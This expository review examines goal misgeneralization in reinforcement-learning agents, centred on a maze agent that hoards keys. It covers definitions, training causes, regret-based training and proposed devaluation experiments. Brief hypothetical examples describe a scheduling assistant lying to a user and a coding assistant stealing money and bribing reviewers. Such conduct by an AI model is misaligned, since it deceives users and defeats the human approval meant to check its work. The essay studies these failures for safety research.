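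The researchers suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions. If so, its attraction to keys is closer to a habit than to a mistaken calculation about doors. The experiment shows that an agent can have such an attraction and otherwise pursue its goal well, but it can't establish why the much smaller network in the maze behaved as it did, since that network learned about keys only from opening chests.

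Arghal and colleagues also looked for wrong beliefs, though on grids without keys. They trained small classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so mistaken beliefs could explain many of the model's errors. However, the reconstructions got only about 70 per cent of the squares right, and some of the matches may be coincidence.

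### Agents and devices

The two standard definitions of goal misgeneralization claim less about the inside of an agent than the word "goal" suggests. Langosco and colleagues took theirs from a method in Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. A device is a system that an observer describes by its responses to inputs, and an agent is one that the observer describes by what it optimises. For an observed path τ, the observer calculates how likely it would be under each kind of description:

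p_agent(τ) = sum over reward functions R of p(τ given R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over devices d of p(τ given d) × prior(d)

The priors represent how plausible each reward function or device was before the observer saw anything. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it gets low reward in the test and p_agent is greater than p_device on average over its paths.

Langosco and colleagues calculated these figures only for scripted paths on a 20-by-20 grid. One script took the shortest path to the square where the goal had been in training, and the calculated probability that an agent had produced its paths was 0.9999. Another script moved at random unless it came across a memorised route, and its probability was about 0.07. The method could therefore distinguish paths that led competently to the wrong place from paths that showed a loss of skill. The team never applied it to the key collector.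 They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define.

If someone extended this version of the method to keys, it would probably not separate the three explanations. Its devices could sense only the type of square in front of them, so none could head for a distant key, and an agent with a habit of approaching the nearest key would look like an agent with a goal. The agents in the calculation chose the best action for some reward function, apart from random slips, so a systematic mistake about the usefulness of keys would look like a reward for keys. Orseau's general version allows for agents with an imperfect model of their environment, but the observer would then need a prior over mistaken beliefs as well as goals.

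Orseau and colleagues do not claim that the method finds goals inside a system. One of their examples is AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without looking ahead. Describing the network as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while describing it as an agent takes only "it wants to win at the game of go". The agent description is shorter, so the method selects it even though the network only reacts. The result also depends on the observer's prior knowledge. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) traces the method to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent.

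By this definition, if Langosco's team calls the key collector a case of goal misgeneralization, they must hold that a goal predicts its movements better than a list of responses does. They could still hold this if the collector turned out to act from habit.

### Behaviour consistent with a goal

Shah and colleagues avoid the comparison with devices. They call behaviour consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well there. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting,

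- the model has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

This definition's first condition, which Langosco's definition lacks, excludes agents that could not do the intended task well even with a little more tuning. This definition also applies to systems that don't involve reinforcement learning, such as Gopher in the experiment with sums.

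Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour, and the goals can change with the setting. An agent might count as pursuing shields on one grid and apples on another without any change in its network. Shah's team therefore doesn't have to claim that the agent carries a single goal from training to test. Their definition covers all three explanations of the surplus shields, as long as the resulting behaviour performs some other task well enough.

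### Ends in a network without a stored reward

Some systems store their goals explicitly. In a toy example, Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights from a user's past choices. It gives weights to cost, stops and night flights, and picks the flight with the highest weighted total. The user dislikes all three, but the assistant learns weights of 1, −5 and 2, which also fit the past choices. It then books an expensive night flight. The assistant values high cost for its own sake, because cost has a weight of 1 in the sum it maximises.

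The key collector has no such list. The game computed the reward during training, and the finished network receives images and outputs moves. Its critic estimates value, but those estimates are an unreliable guide to what the actor pursues. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, the critic gave the highest values to positions at the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. When the team made the wall permeable, the actor ran on through it all 114 times it got there. If it had pursued what the critic valued, it would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. A high value for keys in the key collector's critic would therefore not settle whether keys were a goal for its actor.

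One response is that means and ends don't apply to such a network. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching on the heater even if the heater began to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. The paper says that a trained policy generally isn't an agent once its network is frozen, but that the training process is one. By this definition, the frozen key collector would have neither means nor ends. Keys were a means for the training process, which would have produced a different policy if keys had opened nothing.

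Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical still. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, from behaviour or from internal states, because an observer must first decide what counts as having the goal. For example, looking inside a mouse wouldn't settle whether it wants cheese if it wants it only tomorrow, or only with olives. On their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

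Another response is to define goals by what they do. *Hierarchical Action Control* gives the criterion many experimenters use for animals. An action is goal-directed if it is sensitive to changes both in its consequences and in their value. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) similarly suggests that the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour may be the ability to combine a goal with new knowledge about the world. Neither criterion requires a stored number for reward.

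By this standard, a key is an end for an agent if the agent adapts its route when the way to the key changes, but keeps pursuing the key when it no longer leads to anything else. The key collector meets part of this standard, since it navigated new mazes to reach keys and kept taking them when they opened nothing. Its chase after pictured keys is evidence against keys being an end, because it kept moving although its moves had stopped producing keys. The evidence is consistent with a weak or patchy goal, but also with a flexible habit. Whether a key is an end is still a meaningful question for a network without a stored reward, because it concerns how the agent would respond to specific changes.

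### Whether the difference matters

Someone deciding whether to use the key collector in mazes full of keys may not care why it hoards them. In the example with the junction, the bonus, the wrong estimate and the habit all reduce the agent's return by the same 0.4 per cent. The commenter on Barnett's proposal who asked why internal search should matter took a similar view. This view is right for identifying a failure that has already occurred, because neither of the two standard definitions requires knowing why the agent hoards keys.

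People attribute goals and beliefs to an agent to predict what it will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes this point about situations in which thorough safety tests are impossible. A goal, a wrong estimate or a habit could each explain why the agent failed in the maze, but they lead to different predictions about what it would do with more information, training or skill.

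New information should help most when an agent's estimate is wrong. Once an agent learns that no chest is left, and can use that fact, it has no reason to fetch a key unless it treats keys as an end. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a user called Alice. When Alice asks for a video call instead, the assistant knows what she prefers but tries to talk her into a restaurant by falsely claiming that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. An assistant that had only misjudged her preferences would arrange the call. Information wouldn't stop a habit either, but a simple habit wouldn't lead an agent to argue.

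Training in mazes full of surplus keys would discourage detours in all three agents, because the detours would lose them reward, but the agents might learn different things. An agent with a wrong estimate could learn how a key's worth depends on the number of chests left, and apply this in other mazes. An agent with a habit might lose it only in mazes that resemble the new ones. An agent that treated keys as a goal in themselves might stop making detours that lose reward, but still take surplus keys when doing so loses none. These are plausible expectations rather than findings, and a network could also generalize a weakened habit widely or a corrected estimate poorly.

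If an agent overvalues useless keys because of a wrong estimate, it should do so less as it gets better at predicting what its actions lead to. But if keys are an end for it, better navigation and planning make it a more effective hoarder. Valuing the means to an end can be harmful even if it keeps the agent close to that end. In a three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, such an agent stays at the means forever. Shah's team describes a hypothetical programming assistant whose goal is to have people approve its code. At first it writes useful code, because that is the best way to get approval. Once it is capable enough, it steals money and bribes people to approve whatever it submits.

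These differences are useful only to the extent that we know which explanation is true, and Bellot and colleagues derive limits on what behaviour alone can reveal even about an agent guided by a world model. The key collector may not have such a model. It can't argue with anyone or bribe them, and a network trained only on images of mazes couldn't interpret a message about the number of chests. For this agent, the practical difference is how well the effects of further training would carry over to mazes it hasn't seen.

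## Why training does not rule out the wrong goal

The key, shield and tree agents all trained on a correct reward. Such training discourages a wrong goal only where that goal lowers the agent's reward, and only if the losses are large and frequent enough to stand out from the ordinary variation between episodes. An agent that overvalues a means to an end can go through most of its training without such losses.

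### Why means are easy to overvalue

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to give the agent skills that work elsewhere, and some proxy must coincide with the reward in training but not later. They think both conditions are easy to meet in complex tasks, so the outcome mostly depends on which goal is easier for the agent to learn. Proxies may be easier to learn because they occur more often than the reward or depend on simpler features.

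In the key game, keys correlated with reward more closely than chests did. In a training maze with three keys and ten chests, the agent can open only three chests, so every key can earn a reward but seven chests earn nothing. Adding a key would add a reward, while adding a chest would only shorten the agent's path. An agent that values keys highly and treats any single chest as replaceable is therefore right about the training mazes and wrong only when chests are scarce.

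The timing of keys probably matters more than their frequency. The agent picks up a key first and, through the critic, gets credit for it before any chest opens. Langosco's team suggests that the agent may have learned to pursue keys partly because they are less sparse than the intended goal. An agent can't open more chests than it has picked up keys, so pickups are never rarer than openings. But in a maze full of chests, a key soon leads to an opening, and a skilled agent does both equally often.

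Fetching every key is also a simpler rule than the one the designers wanted. The network only has to detect a key to head for it. To determine whether the key is worth fetching, it has to compare the number of keys it holds with the number of chests left, and in training that comparison nearly always gives the same answer.

An experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows that how easily an agent can detect an object can strongly affect which goal it learns. In their game Cheese on a Dish, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which lies on a dish in most training levels. The network receives each level as a stack of grids, with one marking the cheese and one or more marking the dish. Extra dish grids are exact copies, so they make the dish easier to detect without adding information. With one dish grid, agents were fairly likely to go for the cheese when it was away from the dish,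 even if they had rarely seen this in training. With more copies, ordinary training was much more likely to produce agents that went for the dish. A dish is a landmark rather than a tool, but the mechanism does not depend on that difference.

### Food, evolution and limited agents

The usual comparison is with evolution. Langosco and colleagues point out that natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, yet people tend to care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have. A person eats several times a day but has children at most a few times in a lifetime, so a taste for rich food gets far more frequent feedback than a wish for descendants would. Barnett's comparison of the key collector to the human craving for calories uses the same idea.

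*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) treats evolution as a search for reward functions that lead to reproductive success. Evolution builds primary rewards into an animal. During its life the animal also acquires secondary rewards, which it comes to like because they predict primary ones. A secondary reward fades unless the primary reward still often follows it. Curiosity doesn't fade this way, which is one reason Singh and colleagues regard it as primary. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating.

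Sugar is a primary reward, and people still like its taste when they know it does them no good. The agent came to value keys because chests followed them in training, which is how animals acquire secondary rewards. An agent that kept learning should therefore stop valuing keys that open nothing. The comparison between keys and sugar works better if training as a whole corresponds to evolution and the finished network to an animal. In that case the network could value keys for their own sake, but the comparison is not evidence that it does.

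A limited agent can also do best by pursuing a proxy. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) simulated a bird looking for worms on a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designers care only about worms eaten. The bird can't see a worm until it stands on the same square, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has already checked.

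The researchers searched for the reward function that would lead this bird to eat the most worms. The best one gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to novelty, meaning actions the bird had not recently taken in the same place.

| Bird | Worms per step | Average steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Limited, rewarded only for worms | 0.0000086 | 116,000 |
| Limited, rewarded mostly for novelty | 0.0745 | 13 |
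| Tracks which corridors it has checked | 0.1153 | 9 |

The bird rewarded only for worms did far worse than one moving at random, probably because it kept following plans based on a faulty model of where worms appear. A reward for novelty made a bird search the corridors systematically.

Proxy rewards lost their advantage when the bird's limits were removed. In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Rewarding novelty helped at intermediate planning depths, but no proxy could improve on the true reward once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, the farthest it ever needed to look.

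Nobody chose a proxy for the key collector the way Sorg and colleagues chose the bird's reward function, but their result still suggests how training on a correct reward could favour a proxy. If a network is too limited to work out what each key is worth, simply going after keys may score higher than calculating their value badly, and training favours the policy that scores higher.

### How rare the revealing levels can be

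Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can leave a wrong goal in place if it reduces the agent's reward only in rare levels. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. Training on such levels never penalises an agent for pursuing the proxy as well as possible. In a distinguishing level, such an agent can lose more than a set amount of return.

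Their first theorem covers training that gets close to the best possible average return but doesn't quite reach it, as is usually the case. Returns range from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let ε be the largest allowed shortfall from the best possible average return. If α is no greater than ε, some policy stays within that shortfall and still pursues the proxy perfectly in every level.

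Suppose that 5 per cent of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the other 95 per cent. In the distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, if it earns nothing where the best agent earns everything. Its average loss is therefore at most

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

Training that allows a shortfall of 0.05 does not rule out this agent. If 90 per cent of the levels the agent meets later are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy loses more than 0.5 in each, the average loss is more than 0.45.

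The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Many other policies fall within the same tolerance, including some that pursue the intended goal. Which one an agent learns depends on factors such as how easy the proxy is to detect.

Hoarding keys lowers the return by much less than the worst case in the theorem. In the earlier example with ten keys and five chests, gathering all the keys first lowered the return by about 7 per cent. If one training maze in twenty were like that, the average loss would be 0.05 × 7 per cent, or 0.35 per cent. Even if half the mazes were, it would be only 3.5 per cent. An agent that also ran out of time and left chests closed would lose more.

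### Three keys and ten chests

To test the theorem, the team rebuilt the key game on a 13-by-13 grid in which each square has a 25 per cent chance of being a wall. The chest-rich mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the key-rich mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most three chests in either, so a low score in the key-rich mazes can't be due to a lower maximum, as it might have been in the original experiment. The network also receives the keys in the maze and the keys in its inventory as separate grids, which should make it less likely to confuse the two.

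Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on mixtures of mazes in which the key-rich share ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They also trained some agents on no key-rich mazes and others on only key-rich mazes. They trained each agent for 400 million steps, then tested it on key-rich mazes. Ordinary training in this experiment is domain randomization, which draws new mazes from a fixed mixture throughout.

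With ordinary training, agents overvalued keys unless at least about 10 per cent of the training mazes were key-rich. Even at a share of 1 per cent, an agent had experience with surplus keys in about 31,000 mazes. The program ran 256 mazes at a time for 128 steps each, so each agent went through about three million mazes in total.

The threshold varied between games. It was about 10 per cent in a game where the cheese was usually in the top left corner of the maze, but only about 1 per cent in Cheese on a Dish. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found a large improvement when 2 per cent of levels had a randomly placed coin.

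A low score could also come from a lack of skill, so Abdel Sadek's team made two checks. First, the agents still did well in chest-rich mazes, except for those trained entirely on key-rich mazes, which had never had to manage with three keys. Second, the team recorded how many keys the agents carried on average. An agent that can open only three chests has no use for more than three keys, and the low-scoring agents were the ones that carried more.

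The average number of keys carried is a rough measure, because it doesn't distinguish keys that an agent made a detour for from keys that lay in its path. The agents trained only on key-rich mazes provide a baseline, which the original experiment lacked. They had learned to play exactly the mazes in the test, so their average shows roughly how many keys a competent chest opener picks up on the way.

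### Training where the agent does worst

If levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare, a training program can search for them and use them more often. This doesn't require identifying the proxy, because the program can look for levels with high regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets. An agent that ignores chests in favour of keys has high regret in levels where this makes it miss chests.

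In minimax regret training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce its regret in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training comes within ε of its ideal outcome, the agent's average return is within ε of the best possible under any later mixture of levels. An agent that sees the whole of each level could in principle play it perfectly, so the lowest achievable regret is zero. Coming within ε of that ideal therefore means the agent's regret is at most ε on the worst mixture of levels, and no other mixture can give it more.

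The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything. Two levels may then look alike but require different actions, so some regret is unavoidable. The agent may then have no incentive to improve in levels where its regret is already below that unavoidable amount. The proof also assumes that the adversary can reach every relevant level and that the reward is correct in those levels.

Choosing levels for low returns instead of high regret doesn't work. In the game with cheese in the corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18 per cent of ordinary levels. When the adversary chose levels with low returns, these unsolvable levels made up around 80 per cent of its collection in most runs, and the agents never learned to play well in any kind of level. An unsolvable level has zero regret because no agent could do better, so an adversary that selects for high regret discards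 it.

The team tested two methods that search for high-regret levels. Robust prioritized level replay keeps a collection of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels from the ordinary mixture, estimates the agent's regret in them and keeps those with the highest estimates. In other rounds it trains the agent on levels from the collection. The second method, ACCEL, does the same but also makes 12 small random edits to levels it has just used, such as moving a wall or a key, and keeps the results if the estimated regret is high. In the main experiments its edits never changed the number of keys or chests, so ACCEL could make variants of the key-rich mazes it found but couldn't turn a chest-rich maze into a key-rich one.

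For some runs, the researchers supplied the exact best return in each maze. A program calculated it by checking every order in which an agent could collect three keys and open three chests. In a key-rich maze, there are 720 ways to choose three of the ten keys and put them in order, 6 orders for the chests, and 5 ways to interleave the two so that a key always comes before the chest it opens, which gives 21,600 sequences.

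With exact regret, ACCEL trained agents that did well in key-rich mazes even when only 1 in 100,000 levels in the underlying mixture was key-rich. It was similarly robust in the other two games. Level replay was less robust because it could only reuse distinguishing levels that the mixture supplied. In the key game, these methods took 110 minutes to run, compared with 60 for ordinary training, although the agents learned from the same number of steps.

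Training for longer was a poor substitute for the regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, when 1 in 1,000 levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, ordinary training gradually overcame the problem after the first 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

Minimax regret training limits how much reward an agent gives up for keys, but the agent can still value them weakly for their own sake. An agent that takes a spare key only when doing so doesn't lower its return has zero regret. An agent whose regret is at most 1 per cent in every maze could still make the short detour in the earlier junction example, which lowered the return by 0.4 per cent.

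### Mistakes the agent always makes

Outside small games, researchers usually can't calculate the best possible return, so the training program has to estimate regret from the agent's own attempts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested an estimate that takes the agent's highest return so far in a level and subtracts its current average return there. This worked fairly well in the two cheese games, but so badly in the key game that ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

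The estimate detects a mistake only if the agent has avoided that mistake at least once. In the cheese games, one lucky visit to the cheese is enough. In a maze with many keys and only three chests, the agent would have to open all three chests by chance, which is much less likely.

For example, suppose an agent in a key-rich maze always opens one chest and spends the rest of the episode on keys. In a chest-rich maze, it used to open three chests but now opens 2.6 on average. The figures below ignore discounting.

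| | Key-rich maze | Chest-rich maze |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 3 | 3 |
| Highest return so far | 1 | 3 |
| Current average | 1 | 2.6 |
| True regret | 2 | 0.4 |
| Estimated regret | 0 | 0.4 |

The adversary would discard the key-rich maze, which reveals the hoarding, and keep the chest-rich maze, which hides it. ACCEL would then also edit the chest-rich maze and fill its collection with similar ones. The team suggests this extra flexibility is why the biased estimates misled ACCEL more than level replay. Ordinary training at least kept showing the agent key-rich mazes at a fixed rate.

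ACCEL did better when its edits could change the number of keys and chests. Each edited maze then had a 50% chance of becoming key-rich, whatever the original mixture. ACCEL filled its collection with key-rich mazes even when the mixture contained none, and even when it used the estimated regret. But designers have to realise that the ratio of keys to chests might matter before they can allow such edits, and by then they could add key-rich mazes to ordinary training themselves.

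The researchers propose future work on better estimates. One option is to train a second agent to find the highest return possible in each level. That would help as long as the second agent didn't learn to hoard keys too.

### What earlier training leaves behind

So far the mixture of levels has stayed the same throughout training, or changed only in response to the agent's regret. Many AI systems are instead trained in stages on different tasks. Brown and Young trained maze agents this way, and the agents still favoured features of their first goal after training on a second. The mazes contained no keys or other instrumental items, so the results apply to such items only by analogy.

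Each training stage lasted 3 million steps and had a single goal object, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one stage and 96 had two. The researchers then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they gave every object a score based on the results from three quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. So a network that stores no reward function can still have fairly consistent preferences among objects, including ones that were not in its training.

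Shape usually attracted the agents more than colour did, and the cross attracted them more than any other shape. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the least attractive colour. Agents trained on black objects tended to pursue the shape and ignore the colour. These differences fit the idea that agents learn to pursue whichever feature associated with reward is easiest to detect.

An agent's first goal could also prevent it from learning about a second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on a red cross. The second stage of training instead strengthened its preference for red. The same happened in all the two-stage agents whose goals shared a feature.

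Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the goal object's value to a fixed target and then stops. The object's colour and shape share each increase in proportion to how noticeable they are. From the agents' choices, the researchers estimated noticeability at about 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond. If all values start at zero, and leaving out smaller interactions between features, the colour and shape divide the target value in the same proportion.

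| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Red diamond only | 56% | 0% | 44% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 71% | 29% | 44% |

After the first stage, red alone gives the red cross 56 per cent of its target value. Only 44 per cent remains for the second stage to add, and the cross gets two thirds of that. Psychologists have observed a similar effect, called blocking, in animals that learn to associate signals with food.

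Something similar may happen with keys. Once an agent has learned to collect keys and open chests, it gets nearly all the available reward in chest-rich mazes. In the earlier example, gathering all the keys first reduced its reward there by only 2 per cent. The agent therefore has little error left from which to learn that a key's value depends on the number of chests, just as the other agents had little left from which to learn about crosses.

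The diamond in the last row of the table keeps its full value because nothing in the second stage counts against it. An attraction to keys that lie in the agent's path could persist in the same way, since the agent loses no reward by picking them up.

The order of the stages mattered less than their content. In predicting choices, the full model had an error of 0.151, compared with 0.153 for a version that ignored the order of the stages and 0.204 for one that ignored all but the last stage. Each agent came from a single training run, and all of them used the same kind of network and the same algorithm, PPO.

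## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

The key collector's hoarding could be driven by a goal, a wrong estimate or a habit. To tell which, researchers need situations in which the three lead to different behaviour. More than forty years ago, psychologists worked out how to create such a situation for animals.

### Making the item useless

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whatever they did. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and others an aversion to the free food, which is usually done by pairing the food with illness. When the rats next had the lever, pressing it produced nothing, and the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the others.

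No food arrived during the test, so these rats could not have learned by pressing the lever that it now led to something unpleasant. They must have remembered which food it used to produce. The other rats had an aversion too, so feeling ill cannot explain the difference.

According to *Predictive representations* (2024), rats tend to hold back like this after moderate training but often keep pressing after extensive training, which psychologists interpret as a habit. Researchers can use overfeeding instead of illness, which lets them test the same animal in both conditions. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed a lever less after 45 minutes with the flavour they had worked for than after 45 minutes with another. A trained network is an even more convenient subject because, as Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent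 Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, researchers can copy it exactly and compare copies that differ only in what has happened to them since.

In the maze, fetching a key corresponds to pressing the lever, and opening a chest corresponds to getting the food. The simplest version of the test removes all the chests. An agent that fetches keys only to open chests will stop if it can tell that the chests are gone. An agent that keeps fetching keys may do so out of habit or because it wants keys for their own sake, and the test can't show which. Likewise, a rat that keeps pressing the lever may have a habit or may have come to enjoy pressing it.

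The chest-rich mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues have 3 keys and 10 chests, so at least seven chests always remain, and an agent trained there has never seen a maze without any. If the agent's estimate of a key's worth is wrong, removing the chests might lower that estimate or leave it unchanged, so the agent might collect fewer keys or just as many. A sharp drop in key collecting would be evidence against the agent having keys as a goal, but no drop would be consistent with all three explanations.

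A second test could detect a simple habit of stepping towards the nearest key. Researchers could wall off a key completely, so that the agent sees it but cannot reach it. An agent with this habit will end up pressed against the wall, while an agent that wants the key, or overestimates its value, has no reason to approach unless it misjudges the route. The test is fair because randomly placed walls cut off some keys in training too. However, an agent may have learned from those cases to approach only keys with a clear path, and the test would not detect that more sophisticated habit.

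Shah and colleagues nearly ran a devaluation test with shields, because their long episodes continued after the last monster was gone. The agents with the shortest training lost some but not all of their interest in shields, which is consistent with each explanation. Langosco and colleagues made keys plentiful relative to chests but did not remove the chests.

### When failing the test proves little

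An agent can also fail a devaluation test because what it learned about the outcome never affects its choice of action. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, simulated an animal with no habits. It chose by working out what each action led to, but it also sorted its experiences into situations and learned about each separately. After 30 trials of pressing a lever for food, it had trials in which the food made it ill.

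The simulated animal pressed the lever less if the illness happened in the same surroundings as the lever training. If the illness happened elsewhere, the animal attributed it to a different situation and pressed as much as one that had never associated the food with illness. Yet it could still avoid the food when offered it directly. Researchers had previously taken this combination of behaviors to rule out planning.

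The key collector has no memory, so it can't sort experiences this way during a test. But if researchers trained it that keys are useless using mazes that look different from the usual ones, the training might not carry over to the usual mazes, whatever caused the hoarding.

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the devaluation test. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) uses a task in which an agent can end an episode at either of two places, which give rewards of 4 and 2. Once the agent has learned to go to the first, the reward there falls to 1. The agent experiences this change only within a small area around that place, which it cannot leave without ending the episode. The experiment then tests whether the agent heads for the second place when it starts somewhere else.

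Wan and colleagues tried this with three simple agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. All three did about equally well before the change, but only one adapted. One of the others updated its estimate only for the square it was standing on. The third predicted two steps ahead at a time, on the assumption that it would keep to its old route. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two larger systems that also learn a model of the world, adapted poorly too, and an earlier study had found the same for MuZero.

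None of these failures shows that an agent valued the first place for its own sake. The key collector learned with PPO and has no explicit model of the maze, so it would probably fail too. If it learned next to a chest that chests no longer gave any reward, it might still go on fetching distant keys, whichever of the three explanations is correct. Showing the agent a picture in which a key is visibly useless is more informative than changing the reward.

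Schulz and Scheuber reach a similar conclusion about language-model agents. They propose training identical copies of an agent, some briefly and some at length, then making the outcome worthless and testing the copies without feedback. But they expect behaviour alone to settle little, because an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways. They put more weight on switching off the part of the network that links a cue directly to a response. If a habit is responsible, the agent should then take into account that the outcome is worthless. This test works only if researchers can find that part and separate it from the rest of the network.

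### Pricing a key by the detour

How far an agent will go for a useless key is a measure of what the key is worth to it. Suppose the agent already holds a key, the last chest is D steps away, and a spare key lies k squares up a side corridor in another direction. Opening the chest gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An agent that treats a key as worth b in itself should fetch it first if

b > γᴰ × (1 − γ²ᵏ) / γᵏ

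With γ at 0.999, this comes to about 0.002 per square of corridor. An agent that goes 10 squares for a spare key but no further behaves as if the key were worth about 0.02 of a chest.

A wrong estimate could produce the same cutoff, but moving the chest would help tell the two explanations apart. An agent with the wrong estimate predicts that it will need the spare key later, so it is only choosing whether to get the key before or after opening the chest. A more distant chest means a longer trip back, which gives the agent more reason to get the key first. An agent that values the key in itself and correctly predicts that opening the chest ends the episode can't return for the key, so the chest's distance hardly affects its choice. The table gives the longest corridor each agent would enter before opening the chest.

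| Agent | Chest 10 steps away | Chest 40 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Keys as an end, each worth 0.02 | 10 squares | 10 squares |
| Wrong estimate, spare key expected to earn 0.9 | 3 squares | 12 squares |
| Habit of going to the nearest key | any length | any length |

This test depends on the episode ending after the last chest. Otherwise, the agent that wants keys could also return for the spare one, and its cutoff would grow with the chest's distance too.

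The method has trouble distinguishing a strong goal from a habit. The agent in the earlier junction example, which valued each key at 0.1, would enter any corridor that fits in most mazes, and so would an agent with a habit. With a lower discount factor, detours reduce the return more. At 0.97, with the chest 10 steps away, a 10-square corridor reduces the return by 0.46 of the chest's value instead of 0.02. However, the hoarder would have to learn under that factor from the start, and might become a different kind of agent.

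The published results for key and shield agents report only scores and item counts, which don't show a cutoff. In the nearest measurement, Arghal and colleagues' language model usually chose a route with a useless key over an equally short route without one, which shows a preference for the key when collecting it adds no steps.

### A short course of retraining

Researchers could also take an agent that has learned to hoard keys, give it a limited amount of further training with surplus keys, and measure what changes. Every explanation predicts fewer detours that reduce the agent's reward, so researchers should also test it where collecting a surplus key doesn't reduce reward, or where the maze looks different.

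Researchers could offer the agent two equally short routes to a chest, only one of which passes a spare key. An agent that has corrected its estimate of a key's value should have no preference, while one whose goal is to collect keys should take the route with the key. A habit of collecting keys may also survive in this test, because nothing discourages it, so the test alone can't distinguish a habit from a goal. Mazes with other numbers and colours could help, because a habit is more likely to return there than an error the agent has corrected.

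Any further training can change an agent, so the control should be a copy that gets the same amount of training in the original, chest-rich mazes. Testing unrelated skills would show whether retraining had simply damaged the network.

Experiments with fixed locations suggest that such lessons can spread to very different extents. Shah and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent on levels with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent, and it then found coins anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse in mazes with the cheese anywhere within a region in the top right corner, and it still relied on location until that region was quite large. Both agents trained on varied levels from the start, as did the key agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained on mixtures of mazes. The key-agent results therefore show what a new agent learns from a mixture, but not how an agent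 that already hoards keys changes.

### Reading the critic

The critic produces an estimate for any image, so researchers can edit the image and see how the estimate changes. Suppose one chest is left, the agent holds one key, and the maze contains no others. Adding a second key to the inventory display doesn't change the reward the agent can still earn. If the critic's estimate rises anyway, the critic has learned to value keys but not when an extra key stops being useful.

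The result of adding a spare key to the maze itself is harder to interpret, because the critic learns to predict the reward this particular agent will get, including any reduction from its detours. In the earlier example with a spare key 25 squares down a side corridor, an accurate estimate for a hoarder would drop from 0.990 to 0.942 when the key appears. A lower estimate would show that the critic had correctly predicted the effect of the actor's mistake.

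If the agent collects extra keys because it wrongly estimates their value, the critic should overrate an extra key in the inventory, at least if the actor and critic rely on the same estimate. If the cause is a goal or habit in the actor, there is no definite prediction about the critic. The game never rewarded collecting keys, so training did not push the critic's estimates to reflect the actor's preference for them.

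The CoinRun agent shows how far an actor and critic can diverge. Its critic assigned the highest value to the end wall, but its actor ran through the wall all 114 times. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked at about step 35, when the agent was just short of the wall. Someone who looked only at the critic would have expected the agent to stop there.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. In the training levels, moving right always led to the wall, so training did not force the actor's actions to match the critic's value estimates beyond it.

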